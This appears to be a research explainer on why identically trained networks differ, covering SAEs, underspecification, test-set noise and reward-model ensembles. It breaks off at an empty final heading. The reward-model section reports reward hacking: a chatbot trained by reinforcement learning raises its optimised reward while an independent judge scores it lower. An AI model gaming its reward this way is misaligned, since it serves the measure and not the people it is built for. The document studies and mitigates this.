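# What disagreement between identically trained models shows about learned structure

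## What is trained again, and three ways to read disagreement

Training a neural network involves chance. The software picks the starting weights at random, shuffles the training examples and often makes other random choices. A number called the seed determines these choices. A run is one complete training, and two runs are identically trained if only the seed differs. Such runs usually get about the same test score, but they differ internally and give different answers to some inputs. Because the developers' deliberate choices are the same in both runs, these differences must come from chance.

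In interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break a network's activations (its internal numbers) down into features, which they hope correspond to recognisable things such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the activations of one layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, and they shared 42% of their features. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the result leaves open whether its features are those in one SAE, those in the other, only the shared ones, or all of them.

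### Four trained objects

The same question arises for other tools that people train to judge or inspect AI systems. One is the reward model, which developers train on human preferences to score another model's outputs. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training pushes the reward model to give that answer the higher score. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

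A linear probe is a much smaller model, a linear classifier that predicts a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations. Training the probe means choosing a direction and a cut-off in the space of activations, and does not change the network.

An SAE also leaves the network unchanged. In the notation of *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), it turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector of feature strengths, most of them zero, $f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec}$. The columns of $W_{dec}$ form the SAE's dictionary, and a feature is one direction in that dictionary. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, $S$ penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$ relative to the squared term.

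A safety classifier sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. It might filter toxic comments on a website or block dangerous requests to a chatbot. Developers usually train it on examples that people have labelled.

### What a seed controls

A training run often uses several random seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the data and the random alterations (crops, flips) of the training images. Many networks also need random numbers for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. A study that varies "only the seed" may vary all of these or, like Paulo and Belrose's, only the starting weights.

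The source of randomness can matter surprisingly little for the final result. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source. Pairs of models that differed only in starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Pairs that differed only in data order disagreed on 10.6%, and varying everything at once gave 10.7%. The effects are not additive because training is unstable. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by ten percentage points after three passes through the data. Over many such runs, this change produced roughly as much variability as any of the ordinary sources.

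Some randomness lies outside the seed's control. Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order in which they combine the partial sums can change from one run to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that this order affects the result because computers round at each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, lists operations that vary in this way unless the user switches on deterministic versions, which are often slower. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with every random choice fixed, runs on ordinary processors matched exactly, but the weights of GPU runs drifted apart within 100 steps. Such drift doesn't necessarily change what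 a user would notice. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) found that same-seed reruns of an image generator ended with weights about 5–6% apart but almost identical image-quality scores.

### Re-measuring and re-making

A probe or an SAE is trained on a network that has itself been trained, so a researcher can repeat either training. Re-measuring means training the probe or SAE again on the same fixed network, as Paulo and Belrose did. Re-making means training the network again. A reward model or safety classifier is itself the network being studied, so training it again is always re-making, although the new seed may affect only the last stage of training, which starts from an existing language model.

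Re-measuring one network tests the instrument. If two SAEs disagree about the same activations, the network cannot be the cause, because there is only one network. Re-making the network by training it again tests whether the training recipe determines what the network learns. The two kinds of variation can differ greatly in size. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 image generators that differed only in seed and scored each of them ten times on freshly drawn images. Repeated scores of a single generator had a standard deviation of 0.14, while the averages of different generators had a standard deviation of 0.44. Drawing more images per score would reduce the first number but not the second. Training a probe is different from drawing images, but in both cases an error bar from repeated measurements of one network doesn't show how much the result would vary across training runs.

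A network can depend on a structure that may not reappear when an identical network is trained from a different seed. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine permutations. Given two ways of reordering five objects, a network had to output the result of doing one after the other. Mathematicians can write these permutations as matrices in several distinct ways, known as irreducible representations. The networks all learned to convert the inputs to matrices, multiply them and convert back, but across 50 seeds they used different representations, and different numbers of them. In the network the researchers examined most closely, removing the main representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

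In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found something similar in language models the size of GPT-2 small. The models had to pick the right name to complete a sentence. The researchers replaced the activations of chosen attention heads (components that move information between words) with activations from a different prompt, and counted how often the answer changed to match that prompt. Among models that differed only in seed, some needed two heads replaced for the answer to change at least 95% of the time and others needed three, although all solved the task about 99% of the time.

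### Where two runs can differ

Runs can disagree in their parameters, in their predictions on familiar inputs, or in their predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between measures that compare inner activations and measures that compare outputs. Runs almost always disagree in their parameters, but this alone means little, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function.

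Two SAEs can learn the same three feature directions but list them in different orders. One dictionary might list percentage signs, adverbs of frequency and legal citations, while the other lists legal citations, percentage signs and adverbs of frequency. If the first SAE encodes an activation as (2, 0, 0.5), the second encodes it as (0.5, 2, 0). Both rebuild the same vector, but comparing them position by position would make them look unrelated. They are equivalent solutions because they differ only in the order of their entries. Song and colleagues also disregard scale, since doubling a dictionary entry and halving its strength leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. To remove such differences, researchers first pair each feature in one dictionary with a similar feature in the other. Paulo and Belrose had already done this when they arrived at 42%, so differences in order do not explain their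 result.

Deciding what counts as equivalent still takes some judgement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that do not reappear individually after retraining can still reflect low-dimensional structure that does. Two SAEs may in effect draw different axes on the same plane. This is harmless if a researcher needs only the shared subspace, but serious if they have named each feature.

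### Noise, underdetermination and ill-posed concepts

If two runs still disagree after equivalent solutions are accounted for, the disagreement may be noise, meaning that it shrinks with more samples, test items or averaging and reflects no lasting difference between the runs. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit change ended in test accuracies of 90.0% and 90.12%, a gap of about twelve images in ten thousand, which a fresh test set could easily reverse. The remedy is more measurement. But shrinking with averaging does not by itself show that a disagreement is noise, because averaging over enough runs will steady almost any result, including one where the individual runs have learned permanently different things.

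Underdetermination means that the target is definite, but several different solutions fit the data and objective equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. In the early weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give a growth rate of 0.2. But the share of the population ill at the peak is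 about 30% in the first case and about 5% in the second.

The version that the fitting procedure returns depends on the starting value of $D$. Averaging over many runs does not help much. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the spread of forecasts depends on how one draws the starting values, so the average also depends on that arbitrary choice. More case counts from the same early weeks do not help either, but other kinds of information do, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

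To look for this in large networks, the same team trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, changing only the seed. On held-out ImageNet photographs, the runs averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. Accuracy on the clean photographs was only weakly related to accuracy on the pixelated ones, and the data were consistent with no relation. Choosing the run with the best validation score therefore gives a developer little or no help in finding one that handles pixelation well.

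Pairs of these networks gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet photographs and to 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, and two models that both mislabel a photograph can still disagree by choosing different wrong labels. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared the spread in accuracy across runs with what randomly scattered errors would produce. The spread on ObjectNet was larger than that (p = 0.002), while the spread on ImageNet was not clearly larger (p = 0.203). Some runs were better than others at ObjectNet, but their ImageNet accuracy gave little indication of which.

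Disagreement between models also depends on how much of the training is repeated. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' choices and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so varying only the fine-tuning seed would have missed part of that range. Seed effects have not disappeared with scale, at least in image generation, where Dufour and colleagues found that the spread between seeds stayed at roughly 1–2% of the score across model sizes and training budgets.

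A concept is ill-posed when reasonable definitions or labellers fix it in different ways and nothing in the question determines which to use. For example, when labelling comments as "toxic", one careful labeller will include a slur that members of a group use among themselves, while another will leave it out. More labels from the same mixture of people only measure the split more precisely. The disagreement goes away when someone decides which definition, or whose judgement, the classifier should follow.

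This case can be hard to distinguish from underdetermination. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities, so that a classifier can get the labels right from either the object's shape or the background. Someone who wants a bird detector knows that shape is the right cue, so the target is definite but the data don't convey it. They point out that for traffic signs or medical images it would be sensible to put colour or texture first. They define an underspecification gap as the information that a dataset lacks for a model to perform "as desired". If nobody has settled what they want, no amount of information will close that gap. Comparing seeds is also a poor way to detect an unsettled target, because runs trained on the same labels can all learn the majority's usage and agree closely while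 the labellers remain divided.

Mathematicians have older terms for part of this. Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in 1902, in work on the equations of physics. According to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), his first version required only that a solution exist and be unique. The modern definition, as in the lecture notes *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025), also requires that the solution change continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is called ill-posed.

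An underdetermined problem has no unique solution. The epidemic forecast, for example, has one equation, $\beta - 1/D = 0.2$, for two unknowns. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) points out that in empirical research generally, even a unique solution can be useless in practice if tiny changes in the data change it a lot. Neural network training tends to have both problems. A one-bit change can lead a run to a different solution, which can be just as good by the training objective. Noise need not violate any of the conditions for a well-posed problem, since small errors in the data can still cause only small errors in the answer.

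An ill-posed concept is different from an ill-posed problem in Hadamard's sense. Hadamard's conditions apply to a problem that someone has already stated, with one target. "Is this comment toxic?" has no single target until someone picks a definition of "toxic", so it makes sense to ask whether the data lead to a unique classifier only after that choice.

### Three senses of "real"

Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should not treat an SAE's features as a complete list of those "truly used" by the model. Calling a feature "real" can mean several things, which need different tests. It can mean that the structure is reproducible, so it returns when someone trains again. Song and colleagues regard this as a prerequisite for any search for a network's basic units. It can mean that the network uses the structure, which researchers test, as He and colleagues did, by intervening on it and watching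 the output. Or it can mean that the structure matches the concept it is named after, so that a "truth" probe tracks truth and not, say, how familiar a sentence sounds.

A feature can have some of these properties without the others. Chughtai and colleagues' networks used matrices that were not reproducible. A probe could also find the same direction every time in a network that doesn't use it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the marks predict the label so well, run after run would probably learn to detect them. The feature could return under every seed, and erasing the ink could change the diagnosis, but the feature would still detect ink rather than cancer.

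## 240,000 image classifiers that differ only by seed

When two identically trained models get different test scores, the higher-scoring one may be better, or it may only have been lucky with the test items. Telling these apart takes many runs. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023, revised 2024), Keller Jordan trained a small image classifier 240,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 images for testing. Jordan did 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the training data). At length 0 the networks still have their random starting weights.

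After 64 passes, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst differed by 1.4 points, and the best scored above 95%, making at least a tenth fewer errors than average. After only 4 passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points and the range was 6.6 points.

### Lucky seeds

To find out whether the high scorers were better networks, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and scored every network on both. A network that is really better should do well on both halves. After 64 passes through the training data, networks that did well on one half had almost no advantage on the other. The top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by 0.02 points, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training thousands of these networks and keeping the best would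 therefore gain almost nothing on new images. After short training, scores on the two halves did correlate, so some of those networks really were better than others.

Jordan then tested whether a network's success on one test image was independent of its success on another. Networks classified one image correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If these outcomes were independent, a network would get both right in 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs. The actual figure was 21.83%. The expected and actual figures differed by two percentage points or more for only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images.

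If a network's errors on different images are independent, the variance of its test error across runs is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong and $n$ is the number of test images, here 10,000. For the 64-pass networks this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Equally good networks with independent errors would therefore produce almost all of the observed spread. The more common binomial formula, which assumes the same error rate for every image, overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5 because it doesn't account for the many images that nearly every run gets right.

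### From test-set variance to true variance

A network's true error is its error rate on an unlimited supply of images from the same source. Its variance across runs is smaller than the variance on a test set, and the reason takes only a few steps. Let $e_i$ be 1 if a network gets image $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The test error is the average of the $e_i$, so its variance across runs is

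$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j).$$

The first sum comes from each image's own coin toss. The second is positive when networks that fail on one image also tend to fail on others, as weaker networks would. Because the true error is itself an average over all possible images, its variance, $V$, equals the average covariance between two images drawn at random. A test set contains $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of images. Writing $v$ for the average variance of a single $e_i$, and averaging over possible test sets, we get

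$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error})] = \frac{v}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)V.$$

The covariance of two quantities is never larger than the average of their variances, so $V$ is never larger than $v$. Test-set variance therefore overstates true variance by $(v - V)/n$ on average, an excess that shrinks as the test set grows. Solving for $V$ gives an unbiased estimate:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

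For the 64-pass networks, subtracting the variance predicted by independent errors from the observed variance gives $0.149^2 - 0.145^2 = 0.0222 - 0.0210 = 0.0012$. The factor 10,000/9,999 is too close to 1 to matter here, so the standard deviation of true accuracy is about 0.03 points, or three images in ten thousand. For the 4-pass networks, independent errors predict a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed value is 0.56. The estimate for true accuracy is 0.52, so most of the observed spread comes from real differences between the networks. Similar subtractions are useful wherever a score averages a limited number of samples, as with a chatbot's refusal rate.

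Equally accurate networks can still classify particular images differently. After 128 passes over the training data, two of Jordan's networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. The gap between their accuracy scores is noise and would shrink with a larger test set, but they would still disagree on about one image in twenty.

### Why disagreement matches error

That 5.19% is close to the networks' error rate, which was 5.58% after 64 passes. The two rates could have been further apart, since two classifiers that each get 5% of images wrong would disagree on none if they made identical mistakes, and on 10% if they never failed on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in *Distributional Generalization* (2020) that two classifiers with separate training sets agree with each other about as often as each agrees with the correct labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues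 found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) that this roughly holds even when both networks train on the same data and differ only by seed. In one of their experiments, 100 networks that differed only in starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and an average disagreement of 30.7%.

They attributed the match to class-wise calibration, a property of the runs as a group. Calibration requires that, among all images that 70% of runs call cats, 70% really show cats. Suppose the only other class is dog. On these images, two runs disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The average error is also 0.42, because 30% of runs are wrong on the 70% of images that show cats, and 70% of runs are wrong on the 30% that show dogs. For any share $q$ in place of 70%, both quantities equal $2q(1-q)$, so they are also equal over the whole test set.

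Disagreement matches error across the group of images, but not for each image. In this example, the runs disagree equally often about the cats and the dogs, but they are wrong much more often about the dogs. Disagreement therefore estimates the number of errors without showing which majority predictions are wrong.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the calibration condition is so strong that the result follows almost immediately. The method is attractive because it needs no labels, but checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have no theory of when calibration holds. Kirsch and Gal also examined 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on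 a test set that included images from another source.

The empirical pattern holds despite these objections, at least on familiar data. Even in Kirsch and Gal's experiments, error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. But the objections do undermine the use of agreement as a guarantee of accuracy on unfamiliar data. If every run had learned to detect ink marks instead of cancer, the runs would agree about unmarked lesions while making the same mistakes.

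### A formula for two classes

Calibration also makes it possible to predict the spread of test scores from the error rate alone. With two classes, if a share $q$ of runs call an image a cat, the variance of $e_i$ is $q(1-q)$ whichever label is correct. The average error is the average of $2q(1-q)$, so $v$ is half the error rate. Putting this into the earlier equation gives the result that Jordan proves:

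$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error})] = \frac{\text{error}}{2n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)V \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n},$$

where the approximation requires that $V$ be small. Jordan tested it on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread between tasks. For $k$ classes he proves only a lower bound, error$/(kn)$.

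If a two-class safety classifier has 5% error on 2,000 test items, its accuracy varies between training runs with a variance of 0.05/4,000 = 0.0000125, or a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points. The gap between two runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about half a point. A developer who retrains this classifier and sees accuracy move from 95.0% to 95.5% therefore can't conclude that the new version is better.

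This calculation covers only the variation between seeds on one fixed set of items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from variation in the answers to fixed questions, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The two variances add up to the total. In the example, the total variance per item is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The seed contributes 0.025 and the choice of items contributes the remaining 0.0225, so rerunning seeds on the same 2,000 items would miss nearly half of the variance.

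Two models that answer the same questions share some of this luck, so Wang recommends comparing them question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 points to count as different if only their overall scores are compared. Comparing them question by question and averaging several answers per problem reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points.

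### When some seeds really are better

The result for CIFAR-10 depends on the test images coming from the same source as the training images. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet photographs, similar to that on CIFAR-10, and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs. It rose to 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R (which includes many artistic renderings) and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. Fifty runs will typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. These figures exclude test-set noise, so they strengthen D'Amour and colleagues' case that the seed matters more on unfamiliar photographs. Reward models show a similar pattern.

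No seed was best on every test set. Only ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain drawings, had more than a negligible correlation in accuracy. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in document search. They trained 25 retrieval models, which find documents relevant to a query, from 25 versions of BERT that differed by seed. The models reached the same training accuracy, but their scores varied widely on benchmarks from other domains, and the best model on one benchmark could be among the worst on another. These raw score ranges include some test-set noise, so they are weaker evidence than Jordan's estimates.

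Unstable training is the other exception. Jordan fine-tuned the two standard sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For BERT-Base, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For BERT-Large, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, and the worst and best runs were more than 15 points apart. Training several times and keeping the best run on validation data therefore helps with BERT-Large, whereas for BERT-Base the top 15% of seeds on validation data gained 0.09 points on the test set.

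Raw scores can hide the onset of such instability. When Jordan doubled the learning rate (the size of each training step) on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold.

### Seed noise in language model training

Comparing two training recipes requires knowing how much the score varies between runs of the same recipe. This variation depends on the setup, even among image classifiers. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) reports results for nine combinations of network and dataset, each trained 50 times. The standard deviation of test accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points.

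Language model pretraining is fairly steady by this measure. *PolyPythias* (2025) found training largely stable, with some exceptions, across models of five sizes with ten seeds each. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. With five runs per condition, these figures are hardly distinguishable, much as in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers.

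A comparison of training recipes can be convincing when results vary little between seeds. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compared four optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. Across three seeds, the loss of a small model had a standard deviation of at most 0.006. The loss with the paper's new optimizer differed from the losses with two others by 0.018 and 0.032. The new optimizer did better than one of these and worse than the other, and the ranking was the same for every seed.

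*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that training first on artificial data brought large gains on two language benchmarks under all three seeds. The effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, but the ordinary model's score varied by 1.6 points between seeds, so these three runs don't show whether the method helps with grammar.

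Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise itself. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) trained one recipe three times on a trillion tokens (word fragments) and used the spread as its reference for comparing recipes, but warned that this spread may be too narrow. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the three-run estimate to six times it.

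Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, describe a substitute that takes less compute. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. On benchmarks where scores differed more between seeds, a single model's score also fluctuated more between late checkpoints, the copies saved near the end of training. A developer can therefore use one run to rank benchmarks by noisiness. The researchers also divided the spread between different models' scores by this fluctuation, and the ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how well small models predicted which training data would suit a larger one. But a developer cannot tell from the fluctuation within one run whether another seed would have gone badly wrong.

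Ignoring seed noise leads people to credit changes that do nothing. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a study of prize schemes for improving AI training, tested a check that compared one new run with one old run. In 8 out of 20 trials, the check accepted a change that only renamed a variable. Selection also inflates the measured gains of changes that do work, because a lucky run is more likely to pass. In a simulated contest, the total measured gain of the accepted changes was more than twice their true gain. Measuring each accepted change again on fresh runs removes this bias.

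Fine-tuning can be much noisier than pretraining. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points across five seeds (a variance of 12.83). The same experiments gave no evidence for the popular belief that 42 is a better seed than others.

For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks building new training data to improve a model's reasoning in Greek before they retrained one configuration with different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

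Someone choosing between recipes can treat the low score of 68.7 as bad luck with the seed, but it may be a real defect for anyone using that particular model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced the swings mainly to logic questions with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had shifted towards answering "unknown". Testing with more questions would measure that shift more precisely but not remove it.

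## Twenty-five reward models trained on the same preferences

Two reward models can match people's choices equally often on familiar kinds of answers and still push chatbots toward different behavior. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) looked for such differences among reward models built from T5, a family of Google language models.

They pretrained T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size. The pretraining seed determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. Pretraining ended before using all the text once, so models with different pretraining seeds learned from different passages from the same source.

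The TL;DR task used people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the Helpfulness task used comparisons of chatbot replies. In the XSum/NLI task, the reward model predicted whether a summary was consistent with a news article, and it learned from labels on individual examples instead of comparisons.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

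$$p(y_1 \prec y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%. Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to every answer to a prompt changes nothing:

$$[r(x, y_2) + C(x)] - [r(x, y_1) + C(x)] = r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1).$$

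Adding the same constant to the scores of two answers doesn't change how well they fit the data, so scores of 2 and 1 fit exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. These solutions are equivalent for anyone who uses a single reward model to rank answers.

The arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores can change the result when someone combines several models. Suppose that model A gives two answers the scores 2 and 1, model B gives them 11 and 12, and model C gives them 21 and 22. Two of the three models rank the second answer higher, but if a cautious developer takes the lowest score for each answer, the first answer wins 2 to 1. Model A's scores would determine every such comparison because its constant is lowest, and taking the median would always give model B's ranking. Averaging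 avoids this problem because the constants add the same amount to both answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each pair, $\eta\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and $\eta$ was 0.01. Adding $C$ to both scores changes their sum to $r^+ + r^- + 2C$. The penalty is smallest when $C = -(r^+ + r^-)/2$, so training now favours the constant that centres the pair on zero. Model A's scores become 0.5 and −0.5, while B's and C's become −0.5 and 0.5, so the median correctly follows the majority. The XSum/NLI models did not need the penalty because labels on individual examples already fix the level of the scores.

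### Same accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on TL;DR (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on Helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 percentage points).

The models differed much more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose among new answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

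| Size of reward model | TL;DR: same pick, different pretraining | TL;DR: same pick, shared pretraining | Helpfulness: same pick, different pretraining | Helpfulness: same pick, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 45% | 70% | 41% | 62% |
| 770 million | 39% | 65% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |

As model size increased, agreement between models from different pretraining runs stayed roughly level, while agreement between models that shared a pretraining run fell.

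The score gaps matter too, because different picks would have little effect if the best few answers were nearly tied. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above an average summary. That advantage fell to 1.96 points when other models from the same pretraining run did the scoring, and to 1.68 when models from different pretraining runs did. Some drop is inevitable, because picking the highest of 64 scores favours summaries that the model happens to overrate. But models that share a pretraining run tend to overrate the same summaries, so checking the pick only against them would reveal a little under half of the drop seen with models from other pretraining runs.

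Testing on more prompts would measure these gaps more precisely but would not close them, so the gaps are not noise. Several ways of scoring new answers fit the same comparisons, and the pretraining seed influences which one a reward model learns. Eisenstein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2020 paper on underspecification, call reward models underspecified for this reason.

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that its answers receive higher rewards. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting model. During this training on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training continued, especially when $\lambda$ was small, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs.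 Training had moved the summaries away from those that people had compared, and the comparisons provide less information about how to score such summaries.

### Combining five reward models

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built some ensembles from five models with different pretraining seeds, and others from models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. To evaluate the results, they trained a larger T5 reward model on the same comparisons. A selected summary counted as a win if this larger model scored it above a summary from the unoptimised model.

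When the largest reward models chose among 64 summaries, the summary with the highest average score from a pretraining ensemble won 90.0% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and averaged 85.3% for single models. On Helpfulness, with 32 replies to choose from, the win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, in the same order. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average, made little difference.

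The judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Single models again did worst on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles were clearly best on TL;DR, but on Helpfulness the two types of ensemble did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

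The differences were larger under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models on Helpfulness, halving $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.025 let the chatbot move further from its starting point. The judge's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 with averaged fine-tuning ensembles, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with averaged pretraining ensembles. When the judge's score falls while the reward being optimised keeps rising, this is a form of reward hacking, also known as overoptimisation. With larger reward models, the T5 judge's scores showed no such fall for pretraining ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than the T5 judge did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences misses some failures.

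### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

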